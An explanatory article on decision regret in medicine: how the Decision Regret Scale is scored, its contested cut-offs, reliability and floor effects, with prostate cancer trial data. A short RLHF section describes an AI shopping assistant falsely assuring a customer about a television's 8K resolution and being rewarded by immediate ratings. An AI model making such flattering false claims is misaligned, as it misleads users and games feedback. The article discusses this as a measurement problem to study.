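# Decision regret measurement in medicine as a precedent for AI feedback

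## What is decision regret, and why did medicine begin to measure it?

Decision regret is distress or remorse after a decision, tied to the thought that another choice would have been better. Clinical researchers have asked patients about it for decades, and since 2003 they have mostly used one short questionnaire, the Decision Regret Scale. They ask because many treatment choices have no single right answer, so a doctor cannot tell from the medical result alone whether a patient chose well. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem with advice, because a person can like an answer when they receive it and think differently of it after acting on it.

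Suppose a blood test and biopsy show that a 62-year-old man has a small cancer confined to his prostate. He can have surgery to remove the gland, radiotherapy, or active surveillance, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer progresses. Clinicians call such a choice preference-sensitive. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* (Gonçalves, 2021), a review of fertility decisions by women with cancer, uses the term for choices with more than one reasonable option, where the best one depends on the patient's preferences, characteristics and circumstances.

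He will probably ask first which option is most likely to keep him alive. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report on ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Over a median of 15 years, prostate cancer killed 45 of them (2.7%), with no significant difference between the groups, so survival alone gives him no clear reason to choose one option over another.

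On much else the options differ. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, analysed questionnaires that the same men filled in at six months and then every year. Answers like these are patient-reported outcomes, meaning health results that come from the patient directly, without a clinician's interpretation. The two papers together give him these figures:

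| Outcome | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer (median 15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Metastases (median 15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| At least one pad a day for leaking urine (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Moderate or severe effect of sexual problems on quality of life (year 7) | 37% | 42% | 30% |
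| Faecal leakage (year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |

The figures in the monitoring column describe a policy of waiting rather than no treatment, because 46% of the men in that group had gone on to surgery or radiotherapy by year 7. ProtecT's monitoring also relied mainly on a blood test and lacked the MRI scans used today. For that reason, *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of low-risk prostate cancer, warns against applying ProtecT's figures directly to men now under surveillance.

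Even with better numbers, he would still have to make the choice himself. At year 7 the monitoring group had the largest share of men with firm erections, yet more men in that group than in the radiotherapy group reported that sexual problems reduced their quality of life. The difference in function is small and the figures do not explain the mismatch, but how much function a man loses is clearly separate from how much he minds losing it. Donovan and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for how large a difference must be to matter, and left that judgment to patients and their doctors. Some men will accept wearing a pad for a lower risk of metastases, while others would rather live with the cancer. Years later a clinic can test a man's blood and count his pads, but it has to ask him to learn whether the choice was right for him. *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2005)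 cites a survey in which 16% of men were at least somewhat regretful about their treatment for early prostate cancer, whichever treatment they had chosen.

### What counts as regret

The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page, where researchers can obtain the questionnaire, defines decision regret as distress or remorse after a healthcare decision. Gonçalves's definition also includes a comparison, in which the person realises or imagines that a different decision would have led to a better situation now. Connolly and Reb found that definitions in the research literature range from sorrow over any kind of misfortune or mistake to a reaction to making the wrong decision. Most describe regret as an unpleasant mix of thought and feeling that involves comparing what happened with something better that might have happened.

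Disappointment and regret both involve comparing an outcome with an alternative. In the account that psychologists borrowed from economics, they differ in what the person compares the outcome with. A woman with lung cancer feels regret when she thinks of the health she would have had if she had never smoked. She feels disappointment at her bad luck when she thinks of friends who smoked as much as she did and stayed well. For Gonçalves, the difference is self-blame, which is part of regret but not of disappointment.

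The distinction is intuitive, but the evidence for it is thin. Connolly and Reb knew of only one direct test of the account based on comparisons, and that test did not confirm it. Self-blame does not settle the matter either. In a scenario experiment they describe, students end up in a mediocre section of a course, some by choice and others because a computer moved them. Respondents expected considerable regret even from students the computer had moved down from a better section, and more from students who had chosen the move. These were predictions about imaginary students, so they are better evidence of how people use the word "regret" than of what anyone felt. Still, they suggest that a patient who says "I regret it" may partly be reporting bad luck.

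Dissatisfaction with care is easier to distinguish from regret. A man can resent a long wait and a brusque surgeon but remain certain that surgery was right, or praise the staff and still wish he had chosen surveillance. *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) treated satisfaction as a separate measure and tested how closely it correlated with regret. Patients can also think poorly of the result without regretting the decision. Among women with breast implants in one survey that Connolly and Reb cite, 34% said they would now be completely unlikely to choose silicone, but only 16% reported regrets about the reconstruction. In a small study of genetic testing for cancer risk, 8 of 19 patients thought the drawbacks of knowing outweighed the benefits, but only one regretted the test.

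### Regret about the option, the outcome or the process

Connolly and Reb distinguish three kinds of treatment regret by what the patient regrets. Option regret is about the option he chose, as when a man with prostate cancer wishes he had chosen radiotherapy instead of surgery. Outcome regret is about what followed, such as leaking urine or the cancer coming back. Process regret is about how he decided, perhaps in a hurry and before reading anything about the alternatives.

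A person can have any of these kinds of regret without the others. A patient may be sorry that her cancer returned and still stand by her decision to have no further treatment after surgery. Someone may think a treatment was right but regret how casually he agreed to it. Connolly and Reb borrow a non-medical example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which a man drives home drunk from a party, arrives safely, and afterwards bitterly reproaches himself for having driven. They doubt that many people react this way, because people seldom reconsider a choice that turned out well. Szproch and Maguire (2020) use the same three kinds of regret in *A systematic review of the factors associated with regret post-cancer treatment*, which covers 72 studies, and note that the kinds can occur singly or in any combination.

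Connolly and Reb credit a reviewer of their paper with the hypothesis that people regret an option or a process only after a bad outcome prompts them to think about it. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality*, a cohort study, is evidence against a strict version of this hypothesis. Its participants expressed regret about their choice of bowel cancer test before they had a result, which the study explains as self-blame for a poor decision process.

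Connolly and Reb use Decision Justification Theory to explain regret about the option and the process when the outcome is bad. People ask themselves whether the choice, or the way they reached it, was justified. If they conclude that it was not, they feel regret, which is stronger when the outcome is more serious. In every version of one experiment, a soccer team lost a match and respondents judged how much regret its coach would feel. If the team had also been losing before the match, they expected more regret from a coach who had kept the same line-up than from one who had changed it, and they expected the reverse if the team had been winning.

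A single overall question about regret is therefore hard to interpret, because the answer can contain all three kinds in unknown proportions. Connolly and Reb thought separate measures would often be better. In *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions* (2011), Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn later reviewed 32 articles that had developed or used regret questionnaires. They concluded that the existing questionnaires did not capture what researchers by then understood regret to be.

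### Why clinicians started asking

Interest in measuring regret grew as patients took a larger part in medical decisions. Under an older model, the doctor chose and the patient consented. In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's values. Szproch and Maguire describe this as the preferred approach of recent years because it is believed to get patients the care that is right for them, though they add that not every patient wants it. To support it, researchers built decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or web tools that set out the benefits and harms of each option and help people work out what matters to them.

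Developers of a decision aid have to show that it does some good, and the usual medical outcome measures rarely help. Suppose a leaflet leads more men with early prostate cancer to choose surveillance over immediate treatment. Death rates for the two options are so close that comparing survival won't show whether those men decided better. Researchers therefore began to measure the decision itself.

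One thing they measure is decisional conflict, a person's uncertainty about which option to take. According to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decisional Conflict Scale* page, the questionnaire also covers sources of uncertainty that a clinic can address, such as feeling uninformed, unsupported or unclear about one's values. The questionnaire's *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) describes a better decision as one that patients feel is informed and true to their values, that they are more likely to stick with, and that leaves them more satisfied.

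Regret scales assess a decision after it has been made. Brehaut and colleagues developed their five-item scale, scored from 0 to 100, because patients who take more part in decisions have more opportunity to regret them, and because the team could find no validated, reliable tool for measuring that regret. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Evaluation Measures* page lists the regret and conflict questionnaires together, as instruments for one framework of decision support. They are paired in the hope that good information before a decision will spare people regret afterwards. Donovan and colleagues assume this link when they call accurate information about side effects critical to avoiding regret. Connolly and Reb were less sure about the effect of involvement. Taking part may make a decision feel better justified, which should reduce regret, but it also gives patients more to blame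 themselves for.

Regret has since come to be used in two ways, and Gonçalves treats it both as a patient-reported outcome and as an indicator of the quality of a decision. Regret as an outcome is a harm to the patient whatever caused it, but it indicates the quality of a decision only so far as it reflects how the patient came to choose, so regret over bad luck is noise. Joseph-Williams and colleagues asked researchers to be clearer about why they measure regret. Sepucha (2013) reviewed trials of decision aids and found no consensus on how to measure the quality of a decision. Questions about regret can also cause it, as happened to a patient in research on breast cancer surgery described in *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (Marx and Politi, 2022).

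### The same problem in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their output. Typically, a model produces two answers to the same request, and a person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better answer. The choice is recorded as a training label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF relies mostly on immediate ratings, which people give at the end of an interaction, before its consequences are known.

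Rating a limerick immediately causes little trouble, since the reader has the whole poem in view. But the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so a person who rates it immediately is predicting the outcome, based partly on what the model has just told them. Liang and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once someone optimises for it. A shopping assistant that wrongly assures a customer that a television has 8K resolution may get a high rating that evening, and training on that rating makes the false assurance more likely next time.

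Liang and colleagues propose collecting hindsight judgments, which people give once they know some of the consequences. The customer has the television at home and no longer needs to forecast, so the model gains nothing by inflating expectations. As training labels, these judgments should be closer than first impressions to what people would want on reflection. Letting real people suffer the results of bad advice is hard to arrange and ethically awkward, so a model simulates the consequences before the evaluator judges. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants and counted how often they regretted their decisions.

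### The alternative that nobody observes

Regret compares what happened with what would have happened under another choice, and hindsight shows a patient only the first. Five years after surgery, the man with prostate cancer knows that he is alive and that he wears a pad, but he doesn't know how surveillance would have gone. In each group of the ProtecT trial, about 97% of the men had not died of prostate cancer after 15 years, so most men who survive after surgery would have survived without it. Neither he nor his surgeon will ever find out whether he is one of the few whom the operation saved. Under surveillance he might have avoided treatment altogether, like the quarter of the monitoring group who were alive and untreated at the end of the trial's follow-up, or he might have had the same operation a few years later.

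A patient can almost never see how the rejected option would have turned out, so he has to imagine it, and he may not imagine the right alternative. Connolly and Reb list experiments in which people compared their outcome with their situation before the decision, with what they had expected, or with what others got. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022), an account of work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede, mentions research in which people felt more regret when they could see how the rejected option had turned out.

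Someone who has followed an AI system's advice is in much the same position. She sees where the advice led but cannot see where a different answer would have taken her, yet a training label has to record which of two answers was better. The comparison is easier after buying a television, when a customer can look up the features and prices of the other models, than after choosing a career, when nobody can look up how the rejected one would have gone.

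The comparison between clinical regret and AI feedback is an analogy that needs testing. The medical works discussed here do not make it, and Liang and colleagues introduce their method through earlier research on human feedback, not the clinical literature. A regret questionnaire measures how patients feel about their own decision, whereas a training label is a judgment of the adviser. A person can regret a decision that was based on good advice.

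## How is regret turned into a score, and how reliable is the score?

Patients who fill in the Decision Regret Scale (DRS) of Brehaut and colleagues rate five short statements about a decision, and the researcher converts their answers into a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. Completing the scale normally takes less than a minute, according to *Translation and socio-linguistic adaptation of the Maltese version of the decision regret scale* (Brera, Mifsud and colleagues, 2025). Much of what researchers report about how common regret is depends on how the score is calculated.

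### From five answers to one number

PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* protocol tells researchers to name one past decision for the patient to think about, such as having a genetic test, and to avoid an ongoing process such as a diagnostic work-up. The patient then rates each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

Three of the statements favour the decision and two, the second and the fourth, go against it, so a 1 can mean either contentment or regret. Researchers therefore reverse the answers to those two, turning 1 into 5 and 2 into 4. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, give the other steps: subtract 1 from each answer, multiply by 25, and average the five results. If S is the sum of the five answers after the reversal, then

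score = 5 × (S − 5)

and scores can only move in steps of 5. Suppose two men fill in the scale a year after surgery for early prostate cancer:

| Statement | First man | Points | Second man | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It was the right decision | Agree | 25 | Agree | 25 |
| 2. I regret the choice that was made | Disagree | 25 | Disagree | 25 |
| 3. I would go for the same choice … again | Agree | 25 | Neither | 50 |
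| 4. The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree | 25 | Disagree | 25 |
| 5. The decision was a wise one | Agree | 25 | Agree | 25 |
| **Score (average)** | | **25** | | **30** |

The first man has no complaint about his decision and scores 25 only because he never said "strongly". The second man gave the same answers, except that he isn't sure he would choose surgery again. Many studies would still classify the first man as having mild regret and the second as having moderate to strong regret.

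Other combinations of answers produce stranger scores. A woman who strongly agrees that the choice did her a lot of harm, but is otherwise as positive as the form allows, scores 20, which is lower than the first man's score. A patient who ticks "agree" for every statement without reading closely scores 45. Haun, Schakowski and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* that the two unfavourable statements are there to guard against this habit of agreeing. They stop the careless patient from looking perfectly content, but they leave him with a higher score than most patients in most studies.

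Researchers also need to check which scoring rule a study followed. The scoring note in the PhenX protocol leaves out both the reversal and the averaging, so following it literally would give a patient with no regret a score of 200. *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* multiplied by 5 instead of 25, so its scores run from 0 to 20, and a 5 there equals a 25 on the usual 0 to 100 scale.

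### The line at 25

Researchers disagree about where the cutoff of 25 came from. Rühle, Wieland and colleagues (2024), in *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy*, credit it to the 2003 validation study. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, trace it to a different paper, by Sheehan and colleagues, which used 25 to separate moderate from strong regret.

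Becerra-Perez and colleagues adopted the cut-off because several earlier studies had used it. They defended it with the arithmetic above, in which a patient who otherwise "agrees" with the decision reaches 30 if one answer is neutral or worse. This makes the cut-off easy to explain, but hesitation over a single statement is weak evidence of "moderate to strong" regret, and a patient who reports great harm can still score below it. The researchers acknowledged that the field had no consensus on cut-offs and no guidance on which scores matter clinically.

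Studies also label the same range of scores differently. Scores move in steps of 5, so "above 25" and "30 or more" mean the same thing. Becerra-Perez and colleagues call regret in this range moderate to strong, and Rühle and colleagues call it strong. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, Naye, Tousignant-Laflamme and colleagues (2025) call it "important", but add that the scale has no standard cut-off. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, a study of people deciding for patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness, treats any score above 25 as high regret without including that caveat.

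To validate a cut-off, researchers need an independent way of knowing who regrets a decision. Nobody has one, so two teams used a substitute. Xu and colleagues tested how well DRS scores distinguished hospital patients with signs of depression from those without. The area under the curve was 64%, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with signs of depression had a 64% chance of having a higher regret score than a randomly chosen patient without them. Guessing would give 50%. The cut-off that best separated the two groups was 25, the same as the customary one, but the team advised caution because so little clinical evidence supported it.

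Haun and colleagues studied people who had cared for a relative or friend who died of cancer, and used complicated grief as their substitute. The area under the curve was 62%, and the best cut-off was a score of 43. Of the carers who scored above the cut-off, 64% had complicated grief, but so did 43% of those below it. The team called this performance rather poor and recommended the cut-off only for research and for screening followed by a proper assessment. A carer who scores 35 would have strong regret by one standard but fall below the cut-off in this study.

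Neither test settles what a regret score of 25 or 43 means, because a person can be grieving or depressed without regretting a treatment decision, or have serious regrets without being either. Other researchers have chosen a threshold without any such test. One study of spinal surgery set its threshold at 40, which Shen, Louie and colleagues (2024) later criticised as arbitrary in *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction*.

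### What the 2003 validation established

Brehaut and colleagues tried the scale on four groups: women considering hormone replacement therapy after menopause, men considering prostate cancer treatment, women considering breast cancer treatment, and women considering further treatment after breast cancer surgery. They had no established measure of regret to compare the scale with, so they checked whether scores followed the patterns they would expect of regret.

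Patients with higher regret scores were less satisfied with their decisions, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.60 depending on the group and the measure. They also had more decisional conflict (0.31 to 0.52) and rated their overall quality of life slightly lower (−0.25 to −0.27). Regret therefore shares at most 36% of its variation with satisfaction and about 7% with quality of life (the squares of the correlations). This is roughly the right pattern for a regret scale, since regret should be close to dissatisfaction with the decision but not identical to it, and the scale should not simply measure quality of life. Patients who felt differently about their decisions also had clearly different regret scores. Brera and colleagues add that the scale distinguishes people who later changed their decision from people who kept to it.

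The validation study also reported internal consistency, meaning how closely the five answers agree with each other. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of them, r. In its standardised form:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Brehaut and colleagues found alphas from 0.81 to 0.92. With five items, those values correspond to average correlations of about 0.46 and 0.70. Later studies have mostly found lower values:

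| Study | Respondents | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Brehaut and colleagues | Four patient groups | 0.81–0.92 |
| Shen and colleagues | Patients after spinal surgery | 0.93 |
| Haun and colleagues | Bereaved carers | 0.83 |
| Rühle and colleagues | Patients after radiotherapy | 0.76 |
| Becerra-Perez and colleagues | Family practice patients | 0.74 |
| Xu and colleagues | Hospital inpatients in China | 0.74 |
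| *Decision‐Making Readiness* | Lung cancer patients in China | 0.40 |

Researchers usually treat 0.7 as acceptable, so only the last of these falls below the threshold. The Chinese translation used in that study had reached 0.83 in an earlier sample, which suggests that the low value came from how these patients answered. That study's researchers kept the scores for exploratory analysis and advised caution about every result involving regret.

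Statements that repeat each other raise alpha because patients answer them alike, even though the scale captures no more of what regret is. When Brera and colleagues asked eight experts to judge the Maltese version, several thought that "I would go for the same choice" was too similar to "It was the right decision". One remarked that a wise decision is not necessarily different from a right one. The team reworded the statement about making the same choice but kept the one about a wise decision. The overlap was partly a problem of translation, but it is visible in English too, where three of the five statements may be close to paraphrases.

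### The same person on two occasions

Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it cannot show whether a patient would get the same score next week. Suppose a woman fills in the form the day after a worrying scan, when she is low, and gives five gloomy answers. Two weeks later she learns the scan was a false alarm and gives five cheerful ones. Her answers agree with each other both times, which raises alpha, even though her score may have fallen by 30 points.

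Researchers check test-retest reliability by giving the same people the same questions twice, over a period in which nothing relevant should have changed, and comparing the scores. They usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Haun and colleagues note that the original validation included no retest, so for years the evidence for the scale's reliability was mainly that its items agreed with one another.

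Xu and colleagues repeated the scale after one week in a small subsample and found an ICC of 0.71, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.48 to 0.85). Haun and colleagues retested a subsample of 60 carers after a median of 12 weeks and also found an ICC of 0.71 (their abstract gives 0.73). Both figures are just above the customary threshold of 0.7. They are high enough for comparing groups, because errors in individual scores tend to average out.

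For one person they are much less comfortable. Haun and colleagues worked out the smallest change in a carer's score that measurement error would not easily explain:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

With a standard error of 10.74 points, a carer's score has to change by just under 30 points before researchers can tell the change from noise. A carer could therefore go from 0, which means no regret, to just below the usual threshold for strong regret without the researchers being able to detect a real change. For comparisons between group averages, the researchers put the smallest detectable change at 5.29 points.

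Even 30 points may be too small. The average difference between first and second scores was only 0.92 points, and the same paper gives its confidence interval as −40 to +42. An interval that wide makes sense only as the range covering most individual carers' differences. If so, the smallest detectable change would be about 41 points.

Carers of people who have died are a good group for a retest because the treatment is over and its result will not change. A patient who is still recovering may regret an operation less at the second test because she can walk again, so her two scores ought to differ. But the carers' scores also varied widely, which raises the ICC and makes the scale look more reliable than it might elsewhere. Scores in the family practices of Becerra-Perez and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 15. If measurement error there were as large as Haun and colleagues reported,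 the ICC would be nearer 0.5. The error may well be smaller among people who have little to regret, but finding out would require a retest in that kind of sample.

### Do the five statements measure one thing?

A single total makes sense only if all five answers reflect the same underlying feeling. Researchers test this with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether one hidden quantity could produce the correlations between the answers. Calderón Garrido, Ferrando Piera and colleagues gave a Spanish version of the scale to 403 patients six months after treatment to prevent their cancer returning, and found a strong, clear one-factor structure (*Validity and Reliability of the Decision Regret Scale in Cancer Patients*, 2019).

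The single-factor model did not fit in two other samples. Xu and colleagues got an RMSEA, an index of misfit, of 0.42, and Haun and colleagues got 0.14, where values up to 0.06 count as good. Both teams traced the misfit to the second and fourth statements, which were more closely related to each other than a single factor could explain. Once they allowed for this extra link, the model fitted well, with values of 0.05 and 0.06 respectively.

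Both teams blamed the wording, because researchers have to reverse the scores for these two statements, and people often misread such items. Another possible explanation is that these are the only statements that mention regret and harm, while the other three are about whether the decision was right, wise and worth repeating. In the answers that Xu and colleagues report, about 18% of patients agreed that they regretted the choice, but fewer than 1% denied that it had been the right decision. Either many of them misread a statement, or many regretted a decision that they still thought was right. Both explanations predict the same statistics, so factor analysis cannot decide between them, but interviewing patients about their answers might.

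Of the five statements, the one about harm often gets the highest regret score. Tews, Hinz and colleagues (2025), in *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*, found this in most of the earlier studies that reported items separately. This makes sense for head-and-neck cancer, because radiotherapy to the throat can do lasting damage even when it was plainly the best option. In family practice, where decisions seldom do much damage, average scores on the five statements were all between 10 and 14.

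Tews and colleagues also had patients fill in the scale separately for each treatment. Among 69 people who had received radiotherapy, drug treatment and surgery, regret about radiotherapy correlated at 0.80 with regret about drugs and at 0.62 with regret about surgery. Some overlap is natural because patients often received the treatments as a package, but 0.80 suggests that they were partly reporting how they felt about the whole illness, whichever decision the form named.

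Regret scores can be compared fairly between groups only if people with the same amount of regret give the same answers whichever group they are in, which psychometricians call measurement invariance. Otherwise, a difference in scores between men and women, for example, could be a difference in how they use the form. Haun and colleagues found no sign that men and women, younger and older carers, or closer and more distant relatives used the form differently, although only 35 of their 361 carers were men. Xu and colleagues also found no sign of a difference between men and women. Neither team compared people across languages, illnesses or kinds of decision, which are the comparisons readers most often want to make.

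### How common regret is depends on whom researchers ask

Before their study of family practices, Becerra-Perez and colleagues systematically reviewed 59 studies that used the DRS after real health decisions. The mean score across 44 of them was 16.5, and the median of the study averages was 14.3. Both are lower than the score of the first man in the worked example, who merely agreed that he had chosen well. The typical patient in these studies had little or no regret.

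Individual studies are a long way from that average in both directions:

| Study | People and decision | Mean score | Scoring 0 | Above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becerra-Perez and colleagues | 258 family practice patients, a decision from two weeks earlier | 11.7 | 43% | 12% |
| Rühle and colleagues | 207 patients, radiotherapy for various cancers | 13.6 | 43% | 18% |
| Tews and colleagues | 192 patients, radiotherapy for head-and-neck cancer | 23.6 | 27% | 39% |
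| Xu and colleagues | 704 hospital inpatients in Guangdong | 23.8 | – | 40% |
| Naye and colleagues | 1,373 people with chronic pain, their most difficult decision | 28.8 | 16% | 50% |

Researchers in Canada carried out both the first and last studies, but the share of people scoring above 25 is four times as high in the last. Part of the reason is surely the illness, since chronic pain is by definition a problem that treatment has not removed. The choice of decision also matters. Becerra-Perez and colleagues asked about a decision that patients had just made with their doctor, and 45% of those decisions concerned follow-up care. The patients with the least regret most often mentioned things like pregnancy care and annual examinations. Naye and colleagues showed people a list of ten hard choices, including whether to have surgery and whether to stop a treatment, and asked about the one they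 had found most difficult. Half of them had "important" regret about that decision, which does not mean that half of all pain decisions cause regret.

Estimates of regret also depend on who agrees to answer. About a third of the patients whom Rühle and colleagues approached declined, and they were in worse physical condition than those who took part. Among participants, the least able had much higher regret scores than the fittest, so the true share of patients with strong regret in that clinic was probably above 18%.

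Pooling studies doesn't remove these differences. *Systematic review and meta-analysis on the prevalence and determinants of decision regret*, by Men, Chen and colleagues, combined 25 studies of older people with chronic diseases and estimated that 24.8% had regret. The I² statistic, the share of variation between studies that chance cannot explain, was 99.7%. The studies differ so much that their average is a poor guide to the rate at any particular clinic. Tews and colleagues cite another pooled estimate, that 71% of people with head-and-neck cancer had clinically significant regret, which is nearly twice the share of their own sample that scored above 25.

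The measured rate of regret can depend on the questionnaire, even among the same patients. At least two years after surgery for a deformed spine, Shen and colleagues gave 112 people the DRS and a single question asking whether they would have the same management again if they had the same condition. On the DRS, 41% were "not regretful", compared with 63% on the single question.

The gap between the two percentages comes largely from how the team defined "not regretful". Patients had to give the most favourable answer available, which meant one "definitely yes" on the single question but the top answer to all five items on the DRS. The team counted anyone who answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree" even once as regretful. On average, patients expressed about the same amount of regret on both measures, scoring 1.70 on the DRS and 1.67 on the single question, on a scale from 1 to 5.

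Not all researchers use the DRS. Jack Clark and colleagues wrote a separate questionnaire, the Clark scale, for men treated for early prostate cancer. A large prostate cohort study used it, so its regret rates should not be compared directly with DRS rates. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* found 13 studies that gave relatives the ordinary DRS, which researchers had validated only in patients, and others that used adapted versions, a single question or an interview. In one adaptation, relatives said whether they wished the patient had taken more time to decide or had chosen a different surgeon. These are reasonable questions, but the five statements in the original DRS don't cover those regrets.

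### The floor effect

In the family practices, 43% of patients scored 0, the lowest possible score, and the median was 5. Researchers call it a floor effect when many people get the lowest score a questionnaire allows. One patient may be delighted with her decision and another may hardly have thought about it, but both score 0 if they strongly endorse their decisions, so the scale can't show which of them is further from regret.

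The floor also limits the improvement a study can detect. If the average score is 11.7, better care can't lower it by more than 11.7 points, and it can't lower the scores of the 43% of patients already at 0. A treatment or leaflet that made those patients more confident in their choice would not change their scores.

The lopsided distribution also makes averages harder to interpret. Here, a mean of 11.7 reflects most patients having almost no regret and a minority having a good deal, but a clinic where everyone has slight doubts could have the same mean. Becerra-Perez and colleagues tried to transform their scores to be closer to a normal distribution, failed, and sorted patients into three categories instead. Shen and colleagues had the same difficulty and sorted theirs into two. Sorting is a sensible response to lopsided data, but it makes the results depend on cut-offs that nobody has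 properly validated.

Few people choose the answers at the upper end of the scale, which express the most regret, so researchers know little about how those answers work. Xu and colleagues tested whether each step from 1 to 5 marked a higher level of regret. For four of the five statements, the last two steps were not in the expected order. The difference between scores of 70 and 90 may therefore mean less than that between 10 and 30.

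Haun and colleagues found no floor effect among bereaved carers, whose median score was 40. The scale distinguishes between people well when many of them have something to regret, but poorly for the everyday decisions that make up most of medicine.

### What the questions miss, and what they can cause

Good statistical results don't show that a questionnaire covers the right subject. In a 2011 content analysis, Joseph-Williams and colleagues compared the questions in regret questionnaires with what researchers had come to think regret involves, and concluded that the questionnaires were incomplete. Of the articles they reviewed, 10 reported developing a questionnaire and 22 used an existing one.

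Connolly and Reb distinguished regret about the outcome, the option chosen, and how the decision was made. The fourth statement in the DRS is mostly about the outcome, and the others are mostly about the option. None asks how the patient reached the decision. A man who thinks surgery was right but wishes he had not agreed to it in a ten-minute appointment can't report that, unless he takes it into account when rating whether the decision was "wise". The statements also don't name an alternative, although regret by definition involves one. Patients have to supply their own, and the researcher never learns what it was.

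Researchers have since produced an 18-item questionnaire with separate parts for regret about the process, the option and the outcome. A Chinese version tested on 170 cancer patients had an alpha of 0.91 and a test-retest reliability of 0.82. But answering more than three times as many questions is a burden for sick people, and the short scale remains the usual choice.

The questions may also cause the regret they are meant to detect. In *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022) describe a breast cancer patient who came to feel regret when the questions made her look back on her decision. This is a single case, so it cannot show how often this happens. Oman and colleagues ask for clearer definitions and suggest how to develop a better set of questions.

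Nearly all of the patients in Rühle and colleagues' study found the DRS easy to understand, but 29 out of 200 said that answering it caused them considerable distress. That distress may not reflect new regret, since some of those patients may have already regretted their treatment and disliked the reminder. Still, the third statement asks people to imagine making the decision again, and some of them may be doing so for the first time. If that changes how they feel, even a careful retest a week later will mix the effect of the first questionnaire with everything else that affects their answers.

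## What does a regret score respond to?

A patient's regret score may depend on which treatment he chose, how he chose it, how it turned out, what he had expected, and how he feels on the day he fills in the form. Most studies measure only one or two of these factors. *Association of Treatment Modality, Functional Outcomes, and Baseline Characteristics With Treatment-Related Regret* (Wallis, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured most of them in the same 2,072 men.

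The men belonged to CEASAR, a cohort recruited through five American cancer registries. Doctors diagnosed them all in 2011 or 2012 with cancer confined to the prostate. Then 1,136 had surgery, 667 radiotherapy and 269 surveillance. They filled in a survey at the start and four more over the next five years. The team measured regret with the five questions of the Clark scale, one of which is whether the man would choose another treatment if he could. A score of 40 or more counted as significant regret.

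At five years 279 men (13%) had significant regret: 16% after surgery, 11% after radiotherapy and 7% under surveillance. Wallis and colleagues compared the groups by their odds of regret, meaning the number of men with regret divided by the number without. After surgery those numbers were 183 and 953, and under surveillance they were 20 and 249:

odds ratio = (183 ÷ 953) ÷ (20 ÷ 249) ≈ 2.39

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. When regret is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages, but it becomes larger than that ratio as regret gets more common.

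### Three models and a mediator

Surgery patients were younger than the others, and younger men in this cohort reported more regret, so age might explain some of the gap. The team fitted three regression models, which estimate how the odds of regret vary with one factor while holding others fixed.

One model adjusted mainly for factors already set when the men were treated, such as age, education, other illnesses, cancer risk group and how far the man had taken part in the decision. The odds ratio for regret with surgery compared with surveillance was 2.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 4.01), almost the same as the unadjusted figure. For radiotherapy it was 1.53 (0.88 to 2.66), an estimate imprecise enough to be consistent with no difference.

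Another model added later changes in urinary, bowel, sexual and general function, health problems from the treatment, and the men's views of how results and side effects compared with their expectations. In this model the odds ratio for surgery fell to 1.73 (0.99 to 3.02).

The remaining model predicted regret from information available at the outset, adding marital status, social support and function before treatment. Men who were older, had more social support or had participated more in the decision were less likely to have regret five years later.

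Wallis and colleagues conclude from the fall in the odds ratio that functional outcomes mediate the link between treatment and regret, meaning that surgery causes a loss of function, such as erections, and the loss causes regret. But adjusting for function moved the odds ratio only part of the way to about 1, where it would be if surgery patients regretted their treatment no more than other men who had lost the same amount of function. The estimate for surgery shrank by 37% on the logarithmic scale these models use. It also narrowly lost statistical significance, though among men with low-risk cancer it stayed significant, with an odds ratio of 2.08 (1.05 to 4.13).

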